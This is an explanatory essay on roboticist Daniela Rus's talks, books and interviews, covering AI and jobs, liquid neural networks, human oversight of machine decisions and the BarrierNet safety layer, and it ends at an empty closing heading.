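# Daniela Rus's talks and interviews on the future of robots and AI

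## What Rus said about AI fears and jobs before ChatGPT

Daniela Rus is a Romanian-American roboticist who has directed the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology since 2012. She is the first woman to hold the post, according to *The Future of Machine Intelligence* (Beyer, 2016). She completed her doctorate at Cornell in 1993 under the computer scientist John Hopcroft, taught at Dartmouth, moved to MIT in 2004 and later co-founded Liquid AI, a company that builds small, efficient AI models. She works on robots that operate in teams, soft robots made of silicone or sausage casing, and the software that controls them. Throughout her career she has held that a robot needs both a body and a brain. The body (chassis, sensors, motors, batteries) limits what the robot can do, so a box on wheels can't climb stairs, however good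 its software. The brain is the set of algorithms the body needs to do anything.

In August 2024, Rus told the mathematician Steven Strogatz in Quanta Magazine's *Are Robots About to Level Up?* that a robot is a programmable mechanical device that takes in information through sensors, reasons about it and exerts forces on the world. A chatbot exerts no forces, so at most it counts as a "software robot". The brain of a modern robot often includes a neural network, a program built from many small units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple formula and passes on the output. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on a large set of examples. Generative AI, the branch that uses such networks to produce text, images, code or designs, became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Before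 then, Rus mostly had narrower systems in mind, such as programs that sorted pictures or played a single game.

In a 2015 article for *Foreign Affairs*, Rus imagined an era of "pervasive robotics", in which robots would be as common as computers and smartphones. Robots would fetch milk for breakfast, driverless cars would coordinate to shorten waits, and shop staff would supervise machines that stocked the shelves. She acknowledged that new robots took too long to build, perceived and reasoned poorly, and had brittle communication with one another. A robot that met a situation outside its program stopped, often without being able to report the cause. She repeated the smartphone comparison in Metis Strategy's *The future of robotics with MIT's Daniela Rus* (2021).

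### Why she called the fears inflated

In her September 2017 talk *Remarks about AI*, Rus addressed people who joke about Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, when they hear the word "robotics". She told them that AI is just a tool, neither good nor bad in itself. She then distinguished narrow AI from general AI, which would match or exceed people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Her example of narrow AI was AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which could not play on a larger board, or play chess or poker. She said that nobody had any real idea how to get from narrow to general AI, and that the expert consensus was that even the need to worry was decades away.

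Six months later Rus (2018), in *Rise of the robots*, an essay for the *Financial Times* magazine, gave a blunter verdict: fears of an AI apocalypse were "hugely inflated". Her reasoning runs like this:

1. AI comes nowhere close to people in perception, reasoning, communication and creativity.
2. It also lacks social intelligence and cannot put together unfamiliar combinations of ideas.
3. These limits will hold it back from out-thinking humanity.
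4. So fears of an AI apocalypse are hugely inflated.

Rus's claims about what AI lacks describe the technology as it stood in March 2018. They support a conclusion about the future only if those limits last, and she gave no reason in the essay to think they would. The closest she came was a remark in 2017 that nobody knew a route to general AI, but that is poor evidence of how long the route is. Much of her premise is now out of date, most plainly on reasoning and communication, so the argument as she made it no longer supports its conclusion. One may still think catastrophe unlikely, but on other grounds. The argument also overlooked from the start that people can do great harm with a system that does not out-think anybody, a danger Rus herself stressed in 2024.

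In her 2017 talk, Rus also proposed that people agree on concrete benchmarks for when to start worrying, which could have helped show when her claims were out of date. She argued that the worst case could not happen overnight, so anyone who knew the warning signs could act in time. She did not list any benchmarks, but her own examples of what computers could not do, such as writing a compelling legal brief, would have made a reasonable first list.

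In the same talk, she predicted that self-driving technology would significantly reduce road deaths before the end of the decade. But in 2024 she told Strogatz that self-driving cars operate only in special regions and under special circumstances. She had overestimated self-driving cars and underestimated software for desk work, which matters a good deal for what she said about work.

By 2022 Rus was choosing her words more carefully. In *The Machines from Our Future*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Rus (2022) still rejected the dystopias of film and fiction, but she now described several dangers: neural networks that work as black boxes, so that engineers struggle to anticipate rare and possibly catastrophic failures; growing threats to privacy; authoritarian governments that use AI to curtail freedom; and economic inequality as machines displace human work. She called for an ethics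 and legal framework and wrote that society should rule out some technologies and applications altogether. That May, on WBUR's panel *Remarkable science*, she told a Boston audience that AI was "not at the point of taking down the world". This claim was narrower than her 2018 one because it was explicitly about the present.

### Her case on jobs

Rus dismissed fears of an AI apocalypse, but in her *Financial Times* essay she called the worry about work legitimate. She argued that automation takes over some of the tasks in a job and frees time for others, so the job changes but survives. In 2017 she gave the example of teachers, who would hand over their grading and spend more time with pupils. Lawyers would hand over document review, but computers could not counsel a client or persuade a judge. That year she also said that people and machines "should not be competitors, they should be collaborators",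 at a conference covered in MIT Technology Review's *More evidence that humans and machines are better when they team up*.

Rus's best evidence for collaboration between people and AI came from cancer diagnosis. Reviewing images of lymph node cells, an AI system made errors in 7.5 per cent of cases and human pathologists in 3.5 per cent, but together they erred in only 0.5 per cent. A rate that low means the two mostly made mistakes on different images. If their mistakes were wholly independent, both would be wrong about 0.26 per cent of the time. The accuracy is impressive, but the number of pathologists a hospital will keep employing depends on how many images there are to read and how long each one takes.

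The same question comes up in a taxi example in *Machines and People* (Rus, 2018), her July presentation to the National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation. Her slides describe a city with about 14,000 taxis and 400,000 ride requests a day. With ride-sharing, 3,000 four-seat cars could meet 98 per cent of that demand, with a wait of 2.8 minutes. Rus presented two possible outcomes: the same drivers could work shorter shifts, or fewer drivers could work the same shifts. Another slide reads "Tasks Not Professions", but the taxi example is a good reason to doubt how reassuring that slogan is. When a machine takes over two-fifths of the tasks in an office, the profession survives, but the employer can either give the whole staff better work or employ fewer people.

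Rus used farming as an example of how the economy as a whole adjusts. Agriculture's share of US employment has fallen from 40 per cent in 1900 to 2 per cent, but the descendants of those farm workers are not idle. "Our workforce changed, it didn't disappear", she said in 2017, though she called the process messy and sometimes painful. In 2018 she granted that it had been hard on a whole generation of workers.

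Rus also argued that forecasts tend to be pessimistic because people can see which jobs a technology threatens but not which jobs it will create. She wrote in the *Financial Times* that roughly a third of new jobs had not existed, or had barely existed, 25 years before. For the National Science Board, she listed fourteen job titles that were new within a decade, including app developer, data scientist, social media manager and "chief listening officer". Her argument is a sound warning against overconfidence, but it gives no reason to expect that the new jobs will be numerous enough, or arrive soon enough, for the people who lose the old ones. Most of the fourteen are also office jobs done at a screen, the kind of work now under pressure.

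In 2017 Rus wanted every child to learn coding alongside literacy and mathematics, displaced workers to be retrained, and everyone caught in the transition to have a safety net. Her model for retraining was BitSource, a company in Pikeville, Kentucky, that hired former coal miners and taught them to program. In 2018 she wrote that people had for centuries studied first and worked afterwards, but that in future they would do both side by side throughout their careers. She added that it was still unclear how well such programmes worked and whether they could grow.

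When asked about low-income workers on the WBUR panel, Rus replied that it was easier to send a robot to Mars than to get it to clear the dinner table. She did not think those jobs were close to disappearing, because handling objects was still so hard for machines, but she wanted retraining in place for what might happen in three or five years. ChatGPT came out six months later, and attention moved to people who work with documents.

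Rus kept the argument almost unchanged. When Strogatz asked her in 2024 what people would do once robots could do everything, she answered that this was a long way off and that machines would automate "tasks rather than professions". Nobody in 2000 had anticipated social media or cloud computing, she said, and these now employed designers and artists as well as engineers. But she put more emphasis on the harm automation could do. She said that everyone should worry about its effects, that any transition has "painful aspects", and that society should go forward with empathy and care. She described a man in a warehouse who spent eight hours a day picking up boxes, scanning them and putting them down again. This example fits poorly with her claim about tasks and professions, because a machine that spared him the task would also take over his whole job, and he would need another one.

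### The argument against the job figures of 2026

Much of the recent evidence fits Rus's view better than her critics might expect. US white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, but the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, reported a Goldman Sachs finding that the mismatch between workers and available jobs had shrunk since ChatGPT's launch and was below its pre-pandemic level. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied a group supposedly most at risk. They found no spike in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but had dropped out of the official figures.

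The evidence on the other side is about hiring. Irwin and Brown discuss a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a new nonprofit with more than $500 million for education and training. (Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, lists Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among RAISE US's partners.) The researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth path and compared it with actual employment. The country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million projected. The gap came from employers not hiring workers rather than laying them off.

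The size of such a gap depends heavily on how it is measured. Levanon, the institute's chief economist, estimated it at 3 million for a different group of office sectors in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, and allowed that a generous discount would lower it to 2 million. The cause is even less certain. The November report names AI only as a possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom. The timing is also a problem for the AI explanation, because the decline in office sectors began long before AI threatened more widespread losses, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026).

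The best evidence that AI is a cause comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. In occupations exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The paper controls for shocks to whole firms, so a company that cut back everywhere because borrowing had become expensive would not produce this pattern. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than just assisting with it. The November report found a similar pattern in job postings. In industries that use AI widely, the share of entry-level postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average, while across the broader economy it barely changed.

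These findings can all be true. A young person who fails to get a job in software may take one elsewhere and never be counted as unemployed, which is roughly what we would expect from Rus's farm story. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) draws a comparison with American manufacturing after 2000, which may be a closer precedent than farming. In 2006 unemployment averaged 4.6 per cent and the country had millions more jobs than at its peak in 2000, but it had lost 3 million manufacturing jobs, and factory employment has never come close to recovering. Trade and offshoring caused many of those losses, so the parallel is in how the labor market adjusts, not in the role of technology. It still shows that Rus can be right about total employment while a large group of workers suffers lasting losses.

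Her remedy looks harder to carry out than it did in 2018. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) agree with her that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But they estimate that some 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate, and many are in healthcare and construction. Coal-to-code retraining prepared people for software, which is now one of the fields where economists worry most about beginners.

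Her argument is weakest on hiring. "Tasks, not professions" describes what happens to someone who already has a job. A lawyer, for example, keeps the clients while software takes over the document review. But junior lawyers do document review while they learn to handle clients. If AI is even part of the reason that firms have stopped opening such posts, the profession can survive intact while fewer people enter it. Studying alongside work is also little help to people who have not been hired.

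## The 2024 TED talk and its case for small AI models in robots

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck, then a researcher at Microsoft, gave a talk at MIT about GPT-4, OpenAI's new large language model (a very large neural network trained on text). Rus recalled the talk in Automated's podcast *Daniela Rus on Humanoid Robots, Physical AI, and the Future of Robotics* (2026) and called GPT-4's programming, language and reasoning "absolutely stunning". In 2018 she had said that AI came nowhere close to people in reasoning and communication, among other things.

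Her own research was on much smaller models. At CSAIL's Imagination in Action event in 2023 she spoke about liquid networks, small neural networks whose units follow differential equations and respond faster or slower depending on their input. She called them "compact, interpretable and causal", according to MIT News, which summarised a Forbes article on the talk. She also said they showed great promise under "heavy distribution shifts", meaning conditions very different from those in training.

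That year Rus and her collaborators turned the research into a company, Liquid AI, which has raised more than $250 million, according to TIME's *Daniela Rus* (August 2026). In November 2025 it announced a multiyear deal with Shopify, which will use Liquid's models for search on its e-commerce platform, and in April 2026 it announced one with Mercedes-Benz, which will put them in some of its cars. So Rus has a commercial interest in people believing that small, nature-inspired models are the way forward, though TIME gives no figure for her share. She did not mention the company in her TED talk, but she did say that liquid networks could run on smartphones, robots and "enterprise computers". Her claims may still be true, but her commercial interest is a good reason to check them against the papers.

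### What she told the TED audience

*How AI Will Step Off The Screen And Into The Real World* (2024) opens with a story from Rus's time as a student, when she and her friends stayed up all night programming a robot to cut their professor's birthday cake. They wrote the software for a soft, round sponge cake, but somebody brought a square, hard ice cream cake. The robot flailed and nearly destroyed it. The professor calmly pushed the stop button and called the behaviour a "control singularity". Rus concluded that the physical world is far more demanding than the digital one. The story is also a small example of distribution shift, the problem that liquid networks are supposed to ease.

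She then described AI and robotics as fields that had developed separately. AI could learn and make decisions but was confined to computers, while robots had bodies and could carry out programmed tasks but weren't intelligent. She called the combination "physical intelligence," which uses AI's ability to understand text, images and other information to make real-world machines smarter. It has three parts.

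The first is a small model that runs on the machine itself. A robot fish has no room for a server farm, and Rus showed an AI system on a robot car that failed to detect pedestrians. She said robots need "small brains that do not make mistakes" and proposed liquid networks as the way to build them, though none of the experiments described below comes close to showing a model that makes no mistakes.

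The second part is designing robots from words or pictures. Someone types "Make me a robot that can walk forward", and the system produces the shape, materials, motors, sensors, control program and fabrication files. It then refines the design in simulation until it meets the specification. Rus said going from idea to working machine takes a few hours. She also showed a robotic bunny made from a photo. Software had turned the photo into a flat pattern for printing, but people still folded the layers, strung the motors and wrote some of the code. In 2026, she described to Automated a similar system for designing a robot that operates a syringe. Her group was still writing the paper, and she said the process could "in principle" take a few hours.

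The third part is learning from people. Rus's lab built a kitchen and fitted people with sensors that recorded their muscle activity, posture and gaze as they worked. Video alone would not be enough because it doesn't capture the dynamics of a task, such as how hard someone presses when slicing bread. The lab trains AI on these recordings to teach robots the same tasks. Rus said that these robots move with "grace and agility", but she gave no success rates.

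Near the end she said that "we need human guiding hands over AI sooner rather than later", because people remain responsible for the planet and everything living on it. She did not say who should guide AI or how.

### How a liquid network works

Liquid networks are a kind of recurrent network, which means that they carry an internal state from one moment to the next. Each unit's state is a number, x, that changes over time. In the older continuous-time design, the state fades at a fixed rate while inputs push it up or down. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, a paper that Rus co-wrote, let the input change the rate as well. The equation takes three steps to build:

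1. Start with a state that fades and an incoming signal S: dx/dt = −x/τ + S.
2. Make the signal depend on how far the state is from a level A: S = f(A − x).
3. Substitute and collect the terms in x: dx/dt = −[1/τ + f]x + fA.

Here dx/dt is how fast the state is changing, and τ (tau) is the unit's basic time constant, in seconds. A, a number learned in training, is the level towards which the signal pulls the state. The term f is the output of a small neural network that takes in the current input and the states of connected units. In the version for which the paper proves stability, f stays between zero and a fixed maximum.

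The bracketed term sets how fast the unit responds. If f stays constant, the state closes about 63 per cent of the gap to its resting value in 1/(1/τ + f) seconds. This is the effective time constant, which simplifies to τ/(1 + τf).

If τ is 1 second and f = 0, the time constant is 1/(1 + 0) = 1 second. With f = 4, it is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 seconds, so the unit responds five times as fast. The resting value also changes, from 0 to 0.8A. If A is 1 and the state starts at 0, it reaches about 0.5 after 0.2 seconds. When the input dies away and f returns to 0, the state fades more slowly, with a time constant of 1 second.

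An input can therefore make a unit faster than its basic speed but never slower. Hasani and colleagues also prove that the state stays within fixed limits however large the input becomes, which is useful in a machine with noisy sensors. According to the survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), the design allows units to respond quickly to change and integrate slowly in stable periods. Rus told *Communications of the ACM* that the networks are called "liquid" because the time constant isn't fixed.

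On stage, Rus said that biologists had mapped these equations in *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. The research papers describe the model only as loosely related to the nerve cells of small species. The wiring of the driving network follows biology even less closely. Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), describes four layers modelled on the worm's sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons. But the designers wrote the rules for connecting the layers, and a program picks many of the connections at random.

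The first tests were modestly encouraging. Hasani and colleagues compared liquid networks on seven prediction tasks with four other recurrent designs, including the LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard network from 1997. The liquid network did best on four tasks. In traffic forecasting, its squared error was 0.099, against 0.169 for the LSTM. The LSTM was better at recognising handwritten digits fed in piece by piece, scoring 98.4 per cent against 97.6. Hasani and colleagues warned that liquid networks took more time and memory, and that they weren't the obvious choice where a model must remember things for long.

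Much of the computation went into solving the equation in many small steps. Two years later Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, found an approximate formula for the solution, which let them skip the steps. The new networks trained and ran between 10 and 100,000 times faster than comparable networks that solve differential equations.

### The 19 neurons that steer a car

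Rus illustrated her case with a self-driving car. She said a traditional system had tens of thousands of artificial neurons and steered "by looking at the bushes and the trees", while her liquid network had 19 neurons and steered using the horizon and the sides of the road. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) reported the result. The figure of 19 is correct, but it counts only the neurons in the last stage of the system.

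The camera image goes through convolutional layers, a conventional kind of neural network that detects edges, shapes and other features. These layers reduce the image to 32 numbers, which the 19 liquid neurons, joined by 253 connections, turn into a steering command. The whole system has 75,000 trainable parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), a press release from one of the institutes involved. Rus told Quanta Magazine that the liquid solution has "a couple thousand" parameters, which can only mean the part that controls steering. If so, about 97 per cent of the parameters are in the convolutional layers.

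This makes "19 rather than tens of thousands" a lopsided comparison. A fairer one is with an LSTM that has its own convolutional layers in front, which the researchers also tested and whose activity plot shows 64 cells. Rus put the traditional system at half a million parameters, and the complete liquid system is about seven times smaller. Yuan (2020), writing for the technology site Synced, reported that it was 63 times smaller than a leading convolutional network. Either reduction would matter on a small computer, but both are far smaller than the one implied by comparing 19 with tens of thousands.

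The pictures of where the car "looks" also need careful interpretation. In his thesis, Hasani computed such maps from the convolutional layers, so they show what the conventional part of the system picks out. The liquid neurons partly contribute to this, because the researchers trained both parts together and the control network affects what the layers in front of it learn. Still, an account of all 19 neurons explains only how the system turns 32 numbers into a steering angle. A system like this would miss a pedestrian in the earlier step, when it gets those numbers from the image.

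The best evidence for liquid networks comes from the driving tests. The LSTM made the best predictions on recordings of human driving. The researchers then put the networks in control of a real car on a private track and added more and more noise to the camera images. The LSTM no longer drove properly, while the liquid network still drove well. A good score on recorded data is therefore a poor guide to how a network will drive.

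The difference looks smaller in the later test. Hasani and colleagues drove a modified Lexus along one kilometre of private road at a constant 30 km/h, with a safety driver who took over if the car left its lane. All the trained networks completed the course, including the LSTM and a purely convolutional network. Noise disrupted the attention maps of those two but not those of the liquid networks. So an ordinary network could focus on the wrong parts of the image and still complete an easy course. Rus told Automated that steering a car on an empty road is "not so difficult", and that the hard part is bad weather and people who break the rules.

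### The drones in the autumn woods

For her second demonstration, Rus said her team had trained traditional and liquid networks on summer videos to find things in the woods. All of them learned the task. When the team tried them on drones in the autumn, the background confused the traditional system, while the liquid networks carried out the task "very successfully". The research had appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2023. On stage, Rus did not give the number of flights or each network's success rate, or say what the traditional system was, so her audience could not tell how large the gap was.

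The claim is plausible, because a network that has learned to follow the target and ignore the leaves should cope when the leaves change colour. The noise tests on the car also support it. But the car project produced a counterexample too. According to the project's code page on GitHub, no model trained on recordings from public roads, not even the liquid network, generalised well to the team's private track, which was narrower and had no lane markings. The team had to record a person driving on the track and retrain every model.

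Liquid networks can evidently cope with some changes in their surroundings but not others. In 2020, they failed because of a change that a human driver would barely notice. A company deciding whether to fly a drone over a forest it has never filmed needs to know which changes are safe, and results from a single pair of seasons aren't enough to establish that.

### Whether the networks learn after training

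Rus introduced the drones as proof that liquid networks "continue to adapt after training based on the inputs that they see". Traditional AI systems, she said, are "frozen after training" and cannot improve until the next release. She told Communications of the ACM that liquid networks can adjust to new information or altered environments "without needing retraining from scratch". Most listeners would take this to mean that the drone keeps learning as it flies.

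Hasani and colleagues published separate procedures for training the network and running it, and only the training procedure changes the network's parameters. When the network runs, each step uses the current state x, the input and the trained parameters to compute a new state. The car's driving test also used fixed weights, a saved set that the researchers had picked by hand.

The internal state therefore adapts and, through f, so does the speed of each unit. This is useful but short-lived. If someone resets the state, the drone keeps nothing from the previous flight, and its owner has to wait for the next release to get any lasting change. Other kinds of networks adapt this way too. An LSTM also carries a changing state, and its gates use each new input to set how much of the old memory remains. A chatbot adapts in the same sense when it uses something from earlier in a conversation, with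 its weights unchanged.

The drone result can be explained without assuming that the network learned in flight. Hasani and colleagues write that liquid networks extract a good representation of the task in training and maintain it under heavy distribution shifts. On that account, the network succeeded in autumn because it retained what it had learned in summer. Rus could safely have claimed robustness, but she described the step forward as "AI that adapts after training", which her own papers do not show.

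### Liquid models at larger scale

The 2020 networks were tiny, and it was unclear whether the idea would work in much larger ones. Speed is no longer the main obstacle. The closed-form version takes about as much computation to run as an LSTM, according to *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026). When the input doubles in length, the computation for a closed-form liquid network roughly doubles, while the computation for a transformer, the design behind most large language models, roughly quadruples. Ordinary recurrent networks scale just as well as liquid ones, so this saving comes mostly from recurrence.

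In 2022 Hasani and colleagues, including Rus, recommended the method where data are scarce or irregular, where efficiency matters or where people need to interpret the model. They called transformers "great choices" for language, given plenty of data and computing power. Rus made a much broader claim at TED, that today's AI has a ceiling and people should not settle for it.

Liquid AI has since moved into much larger models. Its LFM2 family ranges from 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters, according to the survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, which calls the designs "liquid-inspired", a weaker description than calling them liquid networks. The LFM2 models and the Shopify and Mercedes-Benz deals show that the company can make models that are small by current standards and that businesses want to use. They give much less support to Rus's argument on stage that people can understand the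 driving network's decisions because it is so small. The smallest LFM2 model has more than 4,600 times as many parameters as the entire driving system, and the largest about 110,000 times as many, which is too many for anyone to work out what the model is doing by going through its neurons one at a time.

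## The 2024 book interviews: misuse, control and trust

In 2024 Rus published two books for general readers, both written with the science writer Gregory Mone. *The Heart and the Chip: Our Bright Future with Robots* argues that robots extend what people can do. In the title, the heart stands for human judgement and care, and the chip for a machine's speed and precision. Rus gave examples on the MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast. Her father loves gardening but has trouble lifting heavy things and digging holes, and a wearable robot could help him put up fences against the deer. Her lab also worked with the opera singer Andrea Bocelli, who is visually impaired, on a belt and necklace that use self-driving technology to help him understand the space around him. According to MIT News, she told the Boston Globe that machines "don't have to compete with humans" because the two have different strengths.

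Rus and Mone largely dismiss stories of robots in revolt in their book. In *Robots aren't magic, but they could give humans 'superpowers'*, an excerpt from the introduction, they compare robots to hammers, repeating Rus's 2017 point that the technology is only a tool. They call general AI "a distant possibility".

*The Mind's Mirror: Risk and Reward in the Age of AI* came out that August and is about AI itself, particularly generative AI. The first part describes seven "powers" that AI gives people, from speed to empathy. The second explains how the technology works, and the third, "Stewardship", covers what can go wrong and what to do about it.

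### The risks and remedies in *The Mind's Mirror*

According to a reader's summary in NetGalley's *Member Reviews*, the technical risks include poor training data, weak security and bias, and the societal risks include misinformation, loss of privacy and overreliance. At the extreme end, the book considers whether AI could speed up the creation of weapons of mass destruction, according to Solventum's *AI talk* (2024), a review on a company blog. In *Navigating the Perils and Promise of AI*, Michael Groen, a retired Marine general who used to direct the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought many of the risks "very speculative" and expected a maturing industry to manage others. His experience gives his view some weight, but deepfakes, at least, soon stopped being speculative. By July 2025 Rus could describe a case in which scammers impersonated a chief executive on a live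 video call and got an employee to transfer millions of dollars.

Rus and Mone, in *An Excerpt from The Mind's Mirror*, illustrate overreliance with a taxi ride Rus took during a public celebration, when barricades had closed several roads. The navigation app didn't show the closures and kept suggesting the same blocked route, and the driver kept following it. They circled the area three times before Rus suggested that he look up and take the longer way round. She worries that people who hand over more of their mental skills will lose the ability to write a clear note or find their way through a city. She also thinks that new ideas depend on what people carry in their heads. Her example is liquid networks, which began when she and the computer scientist Radu Grosu, on a run during a conference, compared the enormous models in self-driving cars with the tiny brain of a worm.

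Rus and Mone support federal oversight of AI development and disclosure to consumers when AI has generated content, according to Publishers Weekly's *The Mind's Mirror* (2024). The book also offers technical measures such as data distillation, which Kirkus Reviews' *The Mind's Mirror* describes as finding the common features of a dataset and building a new one on the same patterns. Another is MIT's VISTA simulator, which generates training data for self-driving cars, including events that a car would rarely meet on the road.

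Disclosure would address one of Rus's fears for young people, that an online "friend" will turn out to be an AI, but it would do little about a criminal with a deepfake, who won't label it. Oversight of developers could do more, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request or close an account. It can't easily do either once a model runs entirely on the user's own phone or laptop, which is where Rus would like more AI to run. Small models therefore make this kind of misuse harder to police, despite their advantages in robots.

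### The supervillains and the missing rules

When Strogatz asked in a Quanta Magazine interview whether the technology had a scarier side, Rus said that the superpowers machines give people "also empower the supervillains". She had left this danger out of her 2018 argument about an AI apocalypse.

She developed the point in a July 2025 talk. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The State of the model* (2025), she said that automated phishing tools can produce thousands of personalised scam messages a minute, so a supervillain no longer needs a team of hackers. She also described Operation Overload, which used free AI tools to make deepfake videos, fake news slides and invented personas that would deepen social divisions. Her examples all involve deception, an old crime that AI mainly makes cheaper to commit.

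Rus was vague about how to prevent misuse. She asked Strogatz what incentives, laws and regulation would keep the supervillains from gaining power, but did not name a law, an agency or a penalty. She did not discuss regulation in her interviews with MIT CSAIL Alliances, Harvard Public Health or Communications of the ACM.

She had been more concrete several years earlier in Capgemini's *Building trust in AI-based decision making*, an undated interview with the consulting firm's research institute. She said policymakers should work out rules for each industry separately. In finance, the question might be why a bank refused someone a loan, and in transport, why a car crashed. She thought self-driving cars needed regulation but left open whether the federal government or the states should write it. She also suggested AI working on people's behalf might need something like a driver's test.

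The driver's test is her most useful proposal, because a regulator could start designing one. But a short test works for people partly because people have so much in common. An examiner who watches someone drive for half an hour can reasonably assume that they will also cope on a narrower road with no lane markings. Rus's team could not assume this about its driving networks, which it had to retrain for a track like that. A test for machines would have to cover many situations that no examiner would think to try on a person.

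Rus does not want to slow the technology down while people work out the rules. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter urging AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to TIME's *Max Tegmark*. The "stewardship" that Rus proposed in 2025 was, she said, "not about slowing innovation" but about guiding it wisely. But in the same talk she said that AI was moving faster than people's ability to build effective governance. If so, guidance will keep coming too late unless governance speeds up or AI slows down, and she did not explain how to speed up governance.

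### Leaving the final decision to a person

In a June 2024 interview with Harvard Public Health, *Do robots have a bright future in public health?* (Adams, 2024), Rus said she would not let an autonomous robot decide whether to cut in surgery. "I wouldn't yield that level of control to machines", she explained.

Her model was a spinal surgery system she had seen at Brainlab in Germany. Surgeons must place screws in the spine very precisely, because a small error can damage a nerve. The work goes like this:

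1. A doctor takes images of the spine.
2. An algorithm proposes where the screws should go.
3. The surgeon corrects the plan.
4. The robot puts in the screws while the doctor supervises.

Robot-assisted surgery combines the surgeon's better judgement with the robot's steadier hand. Rus had told Capgemini, more generally, that the machine should recommend and explain, and that a person should decide.

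The taxi story is a good reason not to rely too heavily on this rule. The driver had complete control of the car and could see the barricades, but he still deferred to the app. A surgeon who reviews one plan before an operation has time, training and a strong reason to check it. Someone who approves hundreds of loan recommendations a day has much less of all three, and may sign whatever the machine suggests. So if the law requires a person to make the final decision, that person also needs the time and skill to disagree with the machine.

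### Reading the network's decisions

Human supervision doesn't help when a car has a fraction of a second to brake, so Rus also wants models that people can trust to act by themselves. She told Strogatz that a vision system with 92 per cent accuracy would make mistakes 8 per cent of the time, which would be a serious problem in a machine that could hurt someone. On the MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast, she said that some of the best object recognition systems were about 90 per cent accurate, and that this made it impossible to rely on them in busy traffic.

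These figures are a useful warning, but they are not accident rates, because a car's camera takes many pictures and a pedestrian missed in one may be detected in the next. If the errors were independent, a system that was wrong 8 per cent of the time would miss the same person in five pictures running only about once in 300,000 tries. The chance is higher in practice because whatever caused the first miss, such as a dark coat or heavy rain, is probably still there in the second picture.

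Rus described two ways to make learned systems more trustworthy. The first is to make the model small enough to understand. In a liquid network with 19 neurons, she said, people can work out what each neuron does and turn the network's decisions into a decision tree. A decision tree is a branching series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or a decision. After a mistake, an engineer could follow the branches to find the one that went wrong.

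This would be valuable to a crash investigator, but the tree only approximates the network and can miss some of the network's behavior, because steering varies smoothly while an ordinary decision tree has a fixed number of possible outputs. The tree also leaves out the conventional layers that process the image first, which is where the system would miss a pedestrian.

### How BarrierNet keeps a robot in bounds

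Her other method, BarrierNet, doesn't require anyone to understand the model. It is a final layer that checks the network's proposed action and changes it if necessary. Rus told Strogatz that it works with any kind of model, including very large ones. People may not know how the network reached its decision, but they know that the decision is safe "according to task specifications".

Take a robot that is driving towards a wall and must stay at least 2 metres away. Let d be its distance from the wall in metres and v its speed towards the wall in metres per second. The safe region is everywhere that d − 2 is zero or more. To keep the robot there, the layer limits its speed in proportion to the room it has left:

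v ≤ 0.5(d − 2)

At 6 metres, the limit is 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2 m/s. If the network outputs 3 m/s, the layer reduces it to 2 m/s, the closest speed that obeys the rule. If the network outputs 1.5 m/s, the layer leaves it unchanged. The limit is 0.5 m/s at 3 metres and zero at 2 metres. A robot that always drives at the limit covers about 63 per cent of the remaining distance to the 2-metre line every two seconds, so it keeps approaching the line without crossing it.

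Engineers had used rules like this, called control barrier functions, for years, but their main drawback was excessive caution. With 0.1 in place of 0.5, the robot would have to slow to 0.4 m/s while still 6 metres from the wall. With 1, it could do 4 m/s there and brake later. The speed limit falls to zero at 2 metres whichever number is used, so the number affects how the robot approaches that line but not whether it may cross it. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021), which Rus co-wrote, lets the network learn the number and vary it with the surroundings. The paper proves that the machine stays in the safe region as long as the number remains positive and doesn't change too abruptly. Its method also handles acceleration and steering on the same principle, with longer formulas.

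The researchers tested the method in simulation. In one experiment, a wheeled robot learned from 100 example routes to steer around a round obstacle with a radius of 6 metres. When the researchers made the obstacle larger, an ordinary network followed the route it had learned and hit the obstacle. BarrierNet and an older kind of safety filter, whose caution was fixed in advance, both avoided it, but BarrierNet stayed closer to the ideal route. In another test, on merging traffic, BarrierNet chose each action in less than a hundredth of a second, while a method that computed the best possible solution took 30 seconds.

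### What the guarantee leaves out

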